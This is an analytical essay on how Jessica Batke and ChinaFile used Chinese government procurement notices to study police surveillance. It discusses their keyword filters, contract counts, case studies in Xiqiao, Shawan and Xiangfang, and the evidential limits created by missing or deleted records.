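# How Jessica Batke Reads Chinese Police Procurement Documents as Evidence

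## The documents and how they were collected and filtered

Government and Communist Party offices in China publicly post procurement notices, or tenders, for many of their purchases. An office posts a notice when it wants to buy something, when it changes its request, and when it has chosen a seller. Police forces use them to buy street cameras, facial recognition software and devices that collect identifying data from passing phones. The notices exist so that companies can bid, but researchers also use them to work out what Chinese security offices buy and what they want it for.

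In October 2020 Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg published *State of Surveillance*, an analysis of about 76,000 such notices, in ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine about China. Batke worked at ChinaFile as a writer and editor from 2017 to 2025, after eight years as a research analyst at the US State Department, according to the magazine. Ohlberg has a doctorate in Chinese studies and is a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund in Berlin. She previously worked on China's media and digital policies at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to ChinaFile.

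Other people had already used procurement documents to describe surveillance in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where the state monitors Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities most heavily. Batke and Ohlberg had also used them on a small scale. In February 2020, ChinaFile's *American Company Sold DNA Analysis Equipment to Security Officials in Xinjiang* drew on procurement documents about one police bureau's plan to buy equipment from the biotechnology company Promega. For the October study, they assembled a large collection of documents and published an account of how they had done it.

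According to that account, a methodology note by ChinaFile, reporting on the ground in China had become so difficult that Batke and Ohlberg did none. They relied instead on the notices, conversations with experts and further research. They could read that a town had ordered 300 cameras, but they could not go and see whether anyone had installed them.

### From an order to a public notice

The purchaser is the office that wants the goods, such as a Public Security Bureau (a local police authority). A middleman company runs the bidding for the purchaser. It writes the attachments, handles the paperwork and posts the notice on the Chinese Government Procurement Network (CGPN), a national website with notices from as early as 2001. According to ChinaFile, a typical notice gives the kind of equipment or service, the planned spending, and how and when companies can bid.

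The CGPN has a separate page for each phase of a purchase: an initial notice, sometimes a notice of changes, and finally an awarded bid notice, which gives the winning company and often the price. One order of cameras can therefore leave three or more records on the site, and some orders leave only an initial notice.

Notices vary widely in detail. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, its request was specific enough for ChinaFile to report that only five were explicitly compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. Many notices have no such breakdown. The most detailed information is usually in the supplemental documents that come with a notice, which include contract templates, bidding rules, technical specifications and occasionally a full feasibility study. A 2017 notice from Shawan county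 in Xinjiang came with a 200-page study that reported 484 existing cameras in the county and set out a plan for 4,791 networked ones.

The Shawan document is unusual because it includes an extended explanation of why the purchaser wanted the goods. Batke and Ohlberg estimate that several hundred notices have one, about one percent of the collection or less. They took their three main case studies from this group because the documents were so detailed. The cases are therefore useful for seeing how some officials reason, but they are not typical of the collection.

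If a middleman company drafts the attachments, the wording may not be the purchaser's own. ChinaFile found that two counties in Gansu had used identical language to request a system that would give every person on camera a daily risk score. The same company may have drafted both requests, but the wording would also match if both counties had copied a common template or higher-level guidance.

### Two keywords, one of them in a fixed place

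To get from the whole CGPN to a usable collection, Batke and Ohlberg wrote two lists of keywords.

One list concerned surveillance of public spaces. Its terms included product names, such as "facial recognition camera", and the names of government programmes, such as Project Sharp Eyes, the national campaign begun in 2015 to cover key public spaces with networked video surveillance. Searching for programme names can find purchases that an office describes only as part of a campaign, without using a listed product name.

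The other list covered purchasers. It included the offices that central planning documents make responsible for surveillance projects, mainly the Public Security Bureaus. It also included several bodies whose mission includes monitoring citizens, such as the Politics and Law Commissions (Party bodies that supervise the police, prosecutors and courts) and the Petitioning Offices, which deal with people who bring grievances to the authorities. The local state and Party offices that oversee all of these were on the list too.

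A notice had to match both lists to be included, and the purchaser keyword had to appear in the field for the purchaser's name. This second condition excludes notices that mention the police only elsewhere in the text. For example, if a school buying cameras specified that the footage must be available to the local Public Security Bureau, a full-text search would count the school's notice as a police purchase.

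Limiting the data to certain kinds of government office makes it more precise but excludes purchases by schools. ChinaFile says explicitly that the data cover only the chosen kinds of office and that other parts of government may be watching people too. This gap matters because police also use cameras that others bought. The Shawan plan, for example, included a platform to collect footage from hotels, internet cafes, petrol stations, schools and hospitals. Police could therefore watch footage from a camera bought by a public hospital, even though the purchase is not in the collection.

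The purchaser list also limits what one can conclude from the breakdown of buyers. In ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, Batke and Ohlberg sorted the awarded bid notices by the words in the purchaser's name. About 65 percent had "public security" in the name, and about 16 percent had "people's government". Another 7 percent came from Political and Legal Affairs Commissions, and 6 percent came from urban management bureaus, which keep order on city streets. Batke and Ohlberg had selected these offices for their connection to policing and social control, so the 65 percent figure does not measure the police share of all surveillance buying in China. Even within this group, the names are a rough guide, since a township government can buy cameras that its police will operate.

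The surveillance keyword could appear anywhere in the notice, including near the bottom of a long text. This rule includes purchases with bland titles, but also notices that mention a surveillance programme only in passing.

The two lists together produced 76,375 notices, posted between 29 June 2004 and 19 May 2020. The researchers collected supplemental documents for about 7,000 of them, or 9 percent. They assumed that they had missed some, so any count that depends on these documents is probably too low. Counts of the notices themselves are probably too low as well, because the collection holds only what was still on the CGPN when the researchers looked. The number of notices fell at the end of 2019 and the start of 2020, but so did the number of notices of every kind on the site, probably in part because of COVID-19, and ChinaFile advises against reading the dip as a change in surveillance.

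### Counting purchases instead of notices

The 76,375 notices represent an unknown number of purchases, because a single purchase can appear as an initial announcement, a modification and an award.

Batke and Ohlberg dealt with this by making a smaller set that contains only awarded bid notices. It has 22,061 entries, or 28.9 percent of the full collection. The full collection therefore has about three and a half notices for every recorded award, but the average purchase did not necessarily generate that many. Some bidding processes failed, some offices may have neglected to post the result, and some results may have vanished from the site afterwards. All of these raise the ratio, and the notices alone are not enough to separate their effect from that of repeated notices for the same purchase.

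The awarded set is the right one for measuring how much was bought, where and when. ChinaFile used it to report that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of all the counties in China, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. The phrase "human face" appeared in one awarded notice from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019. Counting notices in the full collection would have given more weight to orders that were revised, so additional paperwork could have been mistaken for additional purchases.

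The narrower set is less complete because it leaves out purchases that went ahead but have no surviving award notice. Batke and Ohlberg removed the repeats they could and allowed that a small percentage might remain. The missing awards are likely a larger error than the repeats, which would make the awarded figures tend to be too low. The full collection is still better for studying what officials wanted and why, because an office can explain itself at length in a request that never led to a contract.

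### Places and prices

Batke and Ohlberg used a program to find where each purchase took place, since reading tens of thousands of titles would have taken a very long time. The program compared each notice's title and purchaser name with official place names for 2019 from China's National Bureau of Statistics, down to the village level, and assigned the most specific location it could. The county figure for 2019 depends on this step. Because the notices go back to 2004 but the place names are only from 2019, the program could fail to match older notices from counties that had since merged or changed their names.

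A second program extracted the prices, with less success. It found no figure in some notices, and in others the figure was misleading. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* describes a notice from Shawan that listed a budget of 0 renminbi, although its supplemental documents showed that a public-private partnership would cover the project's estimated cost of 105.1 million renminbi. A program that read the budget line correctly would therefore miss the entire cost. Several other notices in the tally also referred to such partnerships, which is one reason ChinaFile treats its national totals, including more than 14.3 billion renminbi for purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, as understatements.

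### The trouble with "ping'an"

The keyword *ping'an* (平安) caused particular difficulty. It is the first two characters of 平安城市, the Chinese name for Safe Cities, a video surveillance campaign that began in 2003. It is also an everyday word for "peaceful" and occurs in many place names. If a police station in a township called Ping'an ordered office chairs, the notice would satisfy both keyword rules.

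Batke and Ohlberg still kept the word on the list because dropping it would have lost them a large number of relevant notices. This is defensible for a first search, since later filtering can remove irrelevant notices but can't recover missed ones. As a result, the headline figure of 76,375 includes some notices unrelated to surveillance. ChinaFile gives no estimate of how many. Unfortunately, the methodology note doesn't include a hand check of a few hundred randomly chosen notices, which would have provided one. For many of the numbers in the article, the researchers ran narrower searches with more specific terms, so this problem affects those numbers less than the total.

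They filtered most strictly for the budget case studies, which compared surveillance purchases in particular places with other local spending. They replaced *ping'an* with five longer terms: safe cities (平安城市), safe townships (平安乡镇), safe campuses (平安校园), safe scenic areas (平安景区) and safety-building (平安建设). They also required a keyword to appear in the title of the notice. An office is unlikely to put "facial recognition" in a title if the purchase is mostly about something else, so the title rule removes notices that mention a keyword only in passing, but it also removes camera purchases with vague titles.

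They then chose seven cities. Each had to appear at least 50 times in the data and already have fairly complete price information, and the group had to be spread widely across the country. Where the program had failed to find a price, they read the document and filled in the figure by hand. The 50-notice minimum makes each city's total less dependent on one or two contracts, but it excludes places that buy little or publish little, so the seven cities' figures should not be scaled up to a national average.

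Comparisons of surveillance spending between places need care. In Zhoukou, a city of some 11 million people in Henan province, surveillance purchases in 2018 came to 270 million renminbi, almost as much as that year's education budget. Beijing's Fengtai district, with 2 million people, had purchases of 127 million, compared with nearly 6 billion for the district's Education Commission. ChinaFile suggests several possible reasons for Fengtai's relatively low spending: it may already have had its cameras, its officials may have withheld notices, or it may just be smaller. Per resident, however, Fengtai spent more than Zhoukou, about 64 renminbi compared with 25.

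The education figures also look odd per resident, at roughly 25 renminbi in Zhoukou and about 3,000 in Fengtai. The gap is so wide that the Zhoukou figure is probably the budget of a city-level bureau, which leaves out most of what the area spends on schools. Batke and Ohlberg did take their comparison figures from the budgets of individual local bureaus, and they could not find every bureau's budget for every year. They also could not confirm how much of the surveillance spending was already included in the police budgets they compared it with. The purchase totals may be low, but they are more reliable than the ratios.

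### Other subjects, other filters

Two months later, Batke and Ohlberg applied the approach to a different market in ChinaFile's *Message Control* (December 2020), which covers the companies that help Chinese officials track and steer what people write online. They used a short list of keywords for public opinion, public sentiment and online commenting, and a notice qualified if one of these terms appeared in its title or in the purchasing agency's name. They did not use a list of approved purchasers. The figures below come from ChinaFile's methodology note for the surveillance study and its *Methodology* for the public opinion study. Percentages are shares of each full collection.

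| | Surveillance | Public opinion monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Surveillance term in the notice and security-related term in the purchaser field | Public opinion term in the title or agency name |
| Dates | 29 June 2004 to 19 May 2020 | 9 January 2007 to 23 August 2020 |
| All notices | 76,375 | 3,108 |
| With supplemental documents | about 7,000 (9%) | about 600 (19%) |
| Awarded bid notices | 22,061 (28.9%) | 1,271 (40.9%) |

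The public opinion rule is looser about who is buying than the surveillance study's rule. Propaganda departments and police appeared most often in the awarded notices, as expected, but ChinaFile also found hospitals, universities, courts, tax offices and the Export-Import Bank of China. A list of likely buyers drawn up in advance would have excluded most of these. The variety of buyers is therefore a real finding, unlike the 65 percent police share in the surveillance study.

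The rule is stricter about where the keyword must appear, so it would miss a monitoring contract with an uninformative title. Because a match in the agency's name was enough, the collection would also include documents from any office with "public opinion" in its name, whatever the office was buying.

Supplemental documents are about twice as common in the public opinion collection, and awards make up a larger share of it. Neither methodology note explains the difference. Some agencies bought from state-affiliated firms without competitive bidding, which might leave fewer preliminary notices for each award, but that is a guess. Whatever the reason, the ratio of document types in one collection may not hold in another.

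For ChinaFile's *Holding Sway* (2023), Batke filtered documents by type of purchaser rather than by surveillance keyword. The study examines the United Front Work Department, the Party organ that cultivates and controls influential groups outside the Party, through some 2,500 notices and related materials from January 2018 to May 2023. The purchases include surveillance cameras outside 85 places of worship in Shandong, hundreds of infrastructure and development projects, and nearly one million renminbi of snow sports equipment for a village amusement park. A surveillance keyword would have kept the cameras but excluded the snow sports equipment, making the department look much more like a police force.

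Her later ChinaFile article on civilian volunteers who assist the police, *The Police's Strength Is Limited, but the People's Strength Is Boundless* (2024), goes back to citing individual tenders alongside interviews, scholarship and social media. Since then she has written mainly about internet censorship, and ChinaFile's list of her articles, which runs to June 2026, includes no newer procurement dataset on police use of AI.

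## What a notice shows about intent, and what it cannot show about use

Batke and Ohlberg counted across the whole set of surveillance notices to see how many places were buying, what they bought and how fast the buying grew. They also closely read supplemental documents, mainly from the few hundred notices in which officials gave reasons. Even notices with little detail can be counted, but the counts can't show why anyone wanted the goods. Close reading can show this only for the small group of offices whose paperwork was unusually full.

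Dozens of the 76,375 notices required cameras that could detect a car entering a town for the first time. Such low counts are best taken as minimums because, as ChinaFile warns, most notices don't list features in that much detail. Close reading can also mislead, by making one vivid document seem typical of the whole country.

### From a wish to an effect

Procurement records are strong evidence that an office wanted a camera, requested it and awarded a contract for it. They are weak evidence that a company delivered the camera, that someone installed it, that police used it, or that its use led to an arrest or persuaded somebody to stay at home.

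| Link | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Feasibility study or statement of purpose in a supplemental document | Whether the purchaser or a middleman company wrote the reasons |
| Request | Initial notice and technical specification | Whether the purchase went ahead |
| Award | Awarded bid notice, with the winner and often the price | Whether the company delivered and the office paid |
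| Delivery | Little in the notices themselves | Whether the goods matched the order |
| Installation | Later notices for maintenance or upgrades, or an inventory of existing equipment | Whether the equipment works |
| Use | Police statements, state media, interviews | How often and how well police use it |
| Effect | Testimony and records of detentions | Whether the technology caused the outcome |

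Contracts sometimes fail after they are awarded. Olcott (2026) reported in *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* that some local governments short of money had delayed or missed payments on existing contracts. In 2024 Hikvision, China's biggest video surveillance company, announced it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang. A person with direct knowledge of the matter blamed payment problems.

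A later request can be better evidence of installation than the original award. An office that pays for camera maintenance presumably has cameras, and an office planning an expansion may list the equipment it already owns. These lists also need some caution, because an office asking for money has a reason to make its existing equipment look inadequate.

### Where the main counts belong

Most of the headline figures from *State of Surveillance* are based on contract awards. The report counts 998 counties as having bought surveillance equipment in 2019 because at least one office in each awarded a contract. A county that ordered a handful of cameras counts the same as one that ordered a whole network.

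The number of awarded notices with the phrase "human face" rose from one in 2009 to 470 in 2019. Officials were contracting for facial recognition far more often, but these figures don't show how many cameras were involved, because a contract might cover five cameras or 300. ChinaFile also found that local governments were still buying fewer cameras designed for facial recognition than other cameras.

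The money figures, such as the 14.3 billion renminbi for Sharp Eyes, are also contract prices. They are what offices agreed to pay, though ChinaFile describes the money as spent. Notices for facial recognition totaled about 8.6 billion, according to ChinaFile, but some of them also mentioned Sharp Eyes, so the two sums can't be added together.

ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of the study, reports growth of nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019 under a heading about purchases. The figure is for procurement notices rather than purchases, and part of the rise could come from offices posting more of their paperwork online.

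More than 8,500 state and Party agencies were purchasers in the roughly 22,000 awarded notices, an average of fewer than three contracts each. ChinaFile treats this as a sign of fragmentation, but it is weak evidence on its own, because thousands of offices could all buy equipment that works together. Requests for integration are better evidence. The number of awarded notices with terms such as "video sharing" and "shared platform" rose every year through 2019. That year, authorities in Beijing sought a platform to combine footage from about 200,000 cameras under different departments. An office that pays to connect its systems probably has systems that are not yet connected, so a request can be quite good evidence of what the purchaser lacked on the day the request was posted.

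### Xiqiao: where to put 300 cameras

Xiqiao is a township of about 300,000 people in the city of Foshan, Guangdong province. In July 2019 its Comprehensive Management, Petitioning, and Stability Maintenance Office, a Party body, issued a notice seeking 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition. ChinaFile's *Xiqiao Township’s Hierarchy of Human Needs* translates an excerpt that sets out how to choose the sites.

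The planners began with four basic needs: clothing, food, housing and transportation. They added five more: culture and education, entertainment, healthcare, finance and leisure travel. People have to go to particular places to meet these needs, so cameras at shops, restaurants, clinics, banks and bus stations would eventually capture nearly everyone.

They then sorted the sites by how people move through them. "Core" points were security checks at stations and airports, where people pass in a fairly orderly line and a camera can get a clear view of each face. The authorities would use cameras there to learn who was in town. "Key" points were the entrances and exits of places such as malls, schools and hospitals. "Auxiliary" points were crossings, pavements and the approaches to scenic spots, where crowds are harder to film.

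This is strong evidence of intent because the planners' reasons determine the locations. They wanted to record the everyday activities of ordinary people. They mentioned violence, robbery and arson, but crime rates play no part in the translated rule for choosing sites.

Some of the reasoning in Xiqiao's plan may have come from outside the township. The planners wrote about a "city" and listed airports, subway stations and ports, which suggests they used a general template. Officials in neighbouring Shunde district, who sought a similar network in 2018, said national and provincial guidance had helped determine where the cameras went. Xiqiao's individual camera locations are harder to copy. According to ChinaFile, they included the local bus station, the Qiaoyuan public bathroom and a spot beside the statue of the goddess Guanyin on top of the township's mountain.

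The notices do not show that any cameras were installed. ChinaFile counted at least six purchases from 2006 to 2019, through which officials hoped to give the township at least 1,400 cameras, including the 300 for facial recognition. A few days later, McGregor (2020), citing ChinaFile, wrote in *The world’s largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash* that officials "have installed" both the 1,400 video cameras and the 300 for facial recognition. This wording changed the claim from purchase to installation and made the 300 sound like an addition to the 1,400. ChinaFile's own wording is imprecise in one place, where it says the 300 new cameras "sit atop" the older network, as if they were already installed.

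### Shawan: from a plan to a partly working system

Shawan, in northern Xinjiang, has just over 200,000 people. Nearly two-thirds are Han, 18 percent are Kazakh and 5 percent are Uyghur. Only 70 of the 4,791 networked cameras in the 2017 feasibility study would have facial recognition, and 50 of those would go in mosques.

The allocation of cameras is better evidence of the planners' intent than the study's long passages about terrorism and "Western hostile forces", since that language is common in official documents from Xinjiang. The planners assigned five out of every seven facial recognition cameras, which cost more than ordinary ones, to Muslim places of worship. They also had a bureaucratic motive, since they judged the county's 484 existing cameras insufficient to meet a central government policy of May 2015.

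On 30 December 2020 ChinaFile published *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*, a follow-up by Darren Byler, a researcher at the University of Colorado, with research by Batke. Byler first used more procurement records to follow the project as far as a contract award. A notice of 11 December 2017 named Shenzhen Jiaxinjie Technology as the winner of a 105 million renminbi contract to build the system. The police would then pay 17.7 million renminbi a year for ten years of maintenance. In January 2018 they sought 82 sets of iris-scanning equipment. In another notice they said they would track "detainees and people undergoing education transformation", a reference to the region's internment camps.

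To trace what followed the plan, Byler turned to local media reports and job advertisements. These indicated that Shawan had put up 42 "convenience police stations", small neighbourhood surveillance posts, in 2017. The feasibility study had called for 77. More may have been built later, but the comparison is a rare measure of how far early results fell short of a plan.

The best evidence that police use a system is a complaint about it. In 2019 the Shawan police noted that they needed to "debug" the system so that checkpoints could identify all legal residents automatically. Police don't usually debug a system that hasn't been built, and the remark implies that this one was not yet working as intended.

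Other items in the follow-up bear less directly on the contract. A regional Party official inspected the police command centre in April 2017, eight months before the award, so the official can't have seen the finished project. Satellite images show what is probably a large detention facility, built in 2019, which an architect estimated could hold between 7,000 and 20,000 people. The images are important evidence about detention, but not about cameras. Two of the most vivid accounts come from outside Shawan. Vera Zhou, a student and former detainee, described setting off an alarm at a mall checkpoint in Kuytun, 64 kilometres away, and a former police contractor described watching camera feeds in Qitai, 370 kilometres away. Both make it more plausible that Shawan had a working system, but they don't confirm its specifications.

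Some of the 50 cameras meant for mosques may also not have been installed as planned, because two of Shawan town's mosques were demolished in early 2018, soon after the contract was awarded.

Byler's conclusion that the police had "bought and operationalized significant portions" of the system seems fair. Byler described data from homes, workplaces and schools all flowing into one platform only as something that would happen if officials carried out the study as planned.

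### Xiangfang: a request for prediction

In 2017 the Public Security Bureau of Xiangfang, a district of the northeastern city of Harbin, posted a notice seeking software with several modules. One would combine a person's phone information, train tickets and hotel stays. Another would use bank card records to reconstruct international financial transactions, and a third would map a person's daily movements so that police could "intervene in advance". The most ambitious module would learn from old case files on terrorism and violence, then "classify and make predictions about all people" to find potential terrorists.

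Linking hotel and rail records mostly requires access to databases. Predicting terrorism is much harder because it requires finding a pattern that holds for people who have not yet done anything. One district would have few cases to learn from, and since hardly anyone commits such acts, even a fairly accurate model would flag many more harmless people than dangerous ones. The technical specification establishes that a district police force wanted to sort the whole population and not just its suspects, but it is no evidence that a company had solved these problems.

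Later reporting gives some reason to think such wishes went largely unmet. In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, called on police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Minxin Pei, a specialist in Chinese governance at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was "reactive" and poor at reading the intentions of people not already under explicit surveillance. Neither was talking specifically about Harbin, but the minister would have had less reason to call for predictive policing if modules like Xiangfang's had been working across the country since 2017.

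### Exaggeration, copied text and Hoffman's reply

Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that companies competing for government contracts probably overstate the accuracy and predictive power of their products. If officials or middlemen take specifications from sales material, the exaggeration gets into the request. In July 2019, for instance, a Party commission in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system that allowed up to 999 blacklists. That number looks like a product limit, and it doesn't show that the commission had anywhere near 999 lists.

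Newer technology raises the same problem. In *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, the New York Times reporter Vivian Wang (2025) describes attending a conference where companies pitched AI to police officers. Wang found it hard to tell which products worked and which were hype, but judged, based on contracts that a state-owned company had won, that some of the technology was "most likely already being used". That is a reasonable guess, but a contract award doesn't show that the police went on to use the technology.

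Copied wording also weakens the evidence. Several documents contain the same sentence about people who "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". Ten notices with that sentence would be better evidence that a central message had reached ten offices than that each office was independently reporting local fears. They may also show that officials expected the message to help justify a purchase.

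Middleman companies write many of the attachments. In *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China's Expanding Surveillance State*, Bouchard reports that Paul Mozur, a Times reporter who worked with bidding documents from ChinaFile, said at a talk that the documents let readers see "exactly what the government wants" in its own words. That claim is too strong for a passage that one of these companies may have drafted, but it is easier to defend for the quantities, locations and budget, which the purchaser at least had to accept.

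Samantha Hoffman, then a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned ChinaFile against the opposite mistake. She accepted that the system was somewhat chaotic but also saw a lot of standardization, including industry alliances among the technology companies. She argued that the projects lasted years or decades and could be effective before they were complete. She also thought that China specialists overrated the technical obstacles and that some of what they considered difficult was already happening.

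Hoffman's point is a good reason not to treat every ambitious specification as fantasy, but it doesn't show that police deployed any particular system they requested. Fragmentation has also persisted. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, found that Xi Jinping had centralized authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy beneath it, and described AI platforms as a workaround. This is compatible with Hoffman's view, since she never claimed the system had to be unified to work.

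Whether the system is effective depends on its purpose. Batke said in the South China Morning Post's *In China, is Big Brother everywhere?* that the authorities did not need one central database for the system to serve their purposes. A few well-connected local systems may be enough to find a particular person, and accuracy may hardly matter for deterrence as long as people believe someone is watching. Procurement notices don't measure that belief, and some complicate the deterrence argument. ChinaFile found requests for equipment that could gather information without disrupting daily life, or that police could operate remotely "to enhance the concealment of use". Such equipment can help police find someone, but it does little to deter people who don't know about it.

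Human Rights Watch had documented purchases for the "Police Cloud", a project to pool citizens' data at provincial level, but the organization's Maya Wang told ChinaFile that it knew much less about whether the data had been combined. The effects of such systems are even harder to trace. In February 2020 the authorities detained the lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had avoided mobile phones while in hiding but sometimes went out to exercise and eat. Facial recognition could have helped them find him, but Wang compared finding definitive proof in such cases to looking for "a needle in the sea".

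### Two hotels in Fuzhou

Reporters can sometimes check an individual request with the people on site. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State*, did this for two hotels in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province. Police there had demanded access to the cameras inside a Sheraton. Its parent company, Marriott, confirmed that the local government had requested footage in 2019 and said it followed local rules on cooperating with law enforcement. This reply supports the claim that a request was made, but it does not confirm a permanent connection to the cameras.

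The police also wanted a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn. The front desk manager told the reporters that the camera there had no facial recognition and sent no video to the police network. The manager may not have known everything about the equipment, and would have had reason to play it down. Whether the video reaches the police matters more than whether the camera itself has facial recognition, because police can run facial recognition on any footage they receive if its resolution is high enough. If the manager was right on both points, the police still did not have the camera they wanted when the reporters asked.

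## Missing and deleted records

ChinaFile could collect a notice only if an office had posted it on the national procurement network and it was still online when the researchers looked. Some provinces post their notices more diligently than others. Officials also have more reason to hide a purchase that would embarrass them abroad than an order for traffic cameras. The collection is therefore not a random sample of what Chinese police and Party offices bought, and collecting more notices in the same way would not correct the bias.

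### The Xinjiang shortfall

Only 176 of the 76,375 notices came from Xinjiang, although the region was greatly expanding its surveillance in those years. Qian and colleagues reported that an iris database built there around 2017 could hold samples from up to 30 million people, more than the region's population.

ChinaFile found only 176 notices from Xinjiang, which had about 25.9 million people in the 2020 census, or 1.8 percent of China's population. If every region had posted notices in proportion to its population, Xinjiang would have had about 1,400, eight times as many. This estimate is rough, since police forces don't buy cameras at a fixed rate per resident. It may well be too low, because a heavily policed region should have bought more than its share.

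Because of missing records, the notices make Xinjiang look like one of the less closely watched parts of China. The gaps affect the national total much less, because another 1,200 notices would raise it by less than 2 percent.

### Was it deletion?

ChinaFile says it "seems likely" that officials deleted some of the region's notices after news reports about them. Batke and Ohlberg infer this from the shortfall and from what they knew about the surveillance build-up. They do not prove it, which would take evidence such as saved copies of notices that later disappeared from the site.

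Other researchers' experience makes deletion plausible. In *The Challenges of Conducting Open Source Research on China* (2023), a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, researchers recalled that in 2017 they could still find and save procurement notices for building work at Xinjiang's re-education camps, often with the camp's address. Darren Byler, who traced the Shawan project, told Bellingcat that documents about the camps were available until about 2019 and that "almost all" had since been erased. That timing is consistent with deletions affecting ChinaFile's collection, which runs to May 2020. But Byler was talking about the camps, which are probably a more sensitive subject than street cameras.

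News reports are unlikely to have cited anything close to 1,200 notices, so deleting only the cited ones would not explain the size of the gap. Deletion could account for the whole gap only if officials had removed all notices on certain subjects, as Byler's account suggests they did for the camps. Even then, they missed some revealing material, because the Shawan notice and its 200-page study were still on the national network when ChinaFile collected them.

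There are several other possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Officials deleted notices after press coverage | Saved copies of pages that disappeared soon after an article, while the rest of the site still worked |
| Offices never posted the notices | Signs of a public bidding process, such as a company's announcement that it had won, but no notice on any site or in any archive |
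| Offices posted them elsewhere | Notices on a regional procurement site that the national site never carried |
| Offices bought outside the network | Budgets or company accounts that record direct contracts |
| Old pages disappeared through ordinary upkeep | Similar losses among other provinces' notices of the same age |
| ChinaFile's location program missed them | Xinjiang place names in notices that the program had not assigned to a region |

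Routine website maintenance is a common cause of missing documents in China. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), found that only 78 percent of links to policy documents still worked within two years of publication. Most of the failures came from inaccessible or updated websites. In about 2 percent of cases, the site worked as before but the document was gone, which MERICS counts as active removal. These figures are for policy documents, so they may not hold for procurement notices. Still, losses of that size would not reduce 1,400 notices to 176, and maintenance on a single national website should affect other regions too.

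The most useful check would compare Xinjiang's share of surveillance notices with its share of all notices on the network, including those for desks and road repairs. If the region had few notices of any kind, poor posting habits would be a good explanation. If it had plenty of ordinary notices but hardly any for surveillance, selective withholding or deletion would be much more likely, and saved copies could help distinguish withholding from deletion. ChinaFile compared surveillance notices with all notices when it examined the drop around the start of COVID-19, but its methodology note has no such comparison for Xinjiang.

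### Which findings the gaps damage

Missing records distort comparisons between provinces most. If two provinces each make 1,000 purchases of surveillance equipment, but 800 notices from one are still online and only 200 from the other, the first will appear to have bought four times as much. Missing notices probably make Xinjiang rank below provinces that bought less.

Missing records can also distort trends over time, though less easily. Calculating surveillance notices as a share of all notices would correct for general changes in posting, such as the fall around the start of COVID-19, but it would not help if officials had become more secretive about surveillance in particular.

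Officials' willingness to publish also changes over longer periods. MERICS found that China's State Council, or cabinet, published 88 percent of its top-level documents in 2015 but only 68 percent in 2022. If publication by procurement offices followed a similar pattern, some of the growth in notices before 2015 would reflect greater openness, and later figures would understate how much the offices bought. Older notices have also had more time to disappear, which makes growth look faster than it was.

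For the same reason, two minimum counts don't give a minimum for the growth between them. The true number of awarded "human face" notices for 2019 is probably higher than the 470 that ChinaFile found, but the number for 2009 may also be higher than the one it found. The increase is surely real, given how little facial recognition police were using in 2009, but "470 times as many" isn't a reliable measure of its size.

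Procurement documents are weakest as evidence that a purchase did not happen. ChinaFile found purchases in 998 counties in 2019, but this does not show that the other two-thirds of counties bought nothing. Their offices may have bought equipment in an earlier year, used another procurement site or left no surviving record.

Missing records do much less to weaken a claim that something happened at least a certain number of times. Finding more notices could only raise the count of 998 counties, though removing a wrongly included notice could lower it. Missing records also don't change the content of a surviving document. Shawan's planners assigned 50 facial recognition cameras to mosques, regardless of how many other counties' plans have disappeared. The missing plans would have shown whether Shawan was unusual.

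### When the award notice is missing

A request with no matching award notice does not prove that the purchase fell through. The notice may never have been posted, or it may have disappeared later. The newest notices in the set are from 19 May 2020, so an office that requested cameras that spring may not have chosen a seller by then.

The filters could also have kept a request in the collection but left out its award notice. A long request might mention Project Sharp Eyes once near the bottom, while the short award notice has only a generic title, a company name and a price.

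An announcement cancelling the bidding would be good evidence that a purchase failed, at least on that attempt, and a later contract to maintain the same equipment would be good evidence that it succeeded. Without either, the outcome is unknown, and a researcher should count the record only as a request, not as a completed purchase.

### Saving the record

Chinese law requires agencies to keep records of bids and make them public. Qian and colleagues reported that, in practice, the documents are scattered across pages that are hard to search and often disappear quickly without warning. Researchers can guard against this by saving a notice as soon as they find it. Byler gave Bellingcat the same advice and said automation had made removals faster over the previous five years.

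Researchers need to save the supplemental documents as well as the page, because the documents are separate Word, PDF or image files. They also need to open and check each saved copy. When Bellingcat tested common archiving tools on Chinese websites and social media posts, some tools captured nothing. Others captured only a pop-up asking the visitor to register, even when the full page had been visible for several minutes first.

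Publishing the originals further protects them and lets readers check translations and read quoted passages in context. ChinaFile has posted the attachments behind its Shawan, Xiqiao and Xiangfang case studies. In December 2022 it added others from the Ningxia region, including a list of religious sites where a county's United Front Work Department wanted to install flagpoles. Many researchers' files are less accessible. Bellingcat found that some exist only on a laptop or an organization's server, with no public inventory of what has survived. A few published originals are not enough to check a national count, which would require the whole dataset.

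Researchers can also look beyond the national network. *Message Control*, Batke and Ohlberg's study of public opinion monitoring, uses an October 2020 notice from the Public Security Bureau of Tieling, a city in Liaoning province. ChinaFile downloaded it by hand from the province's own procurement site because the main dataset did not cover provincial sites. The example shows that these sites hold useful records, but not that the national network lacked this one, since the main dataset ends with a notice from 23 August, before the Tieling notice was issued. To measure how much the national site misses, researchers would need to compare the two sites over the same months and match notices that appear on both to avoid counting them twice.

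### Publicity can close the source

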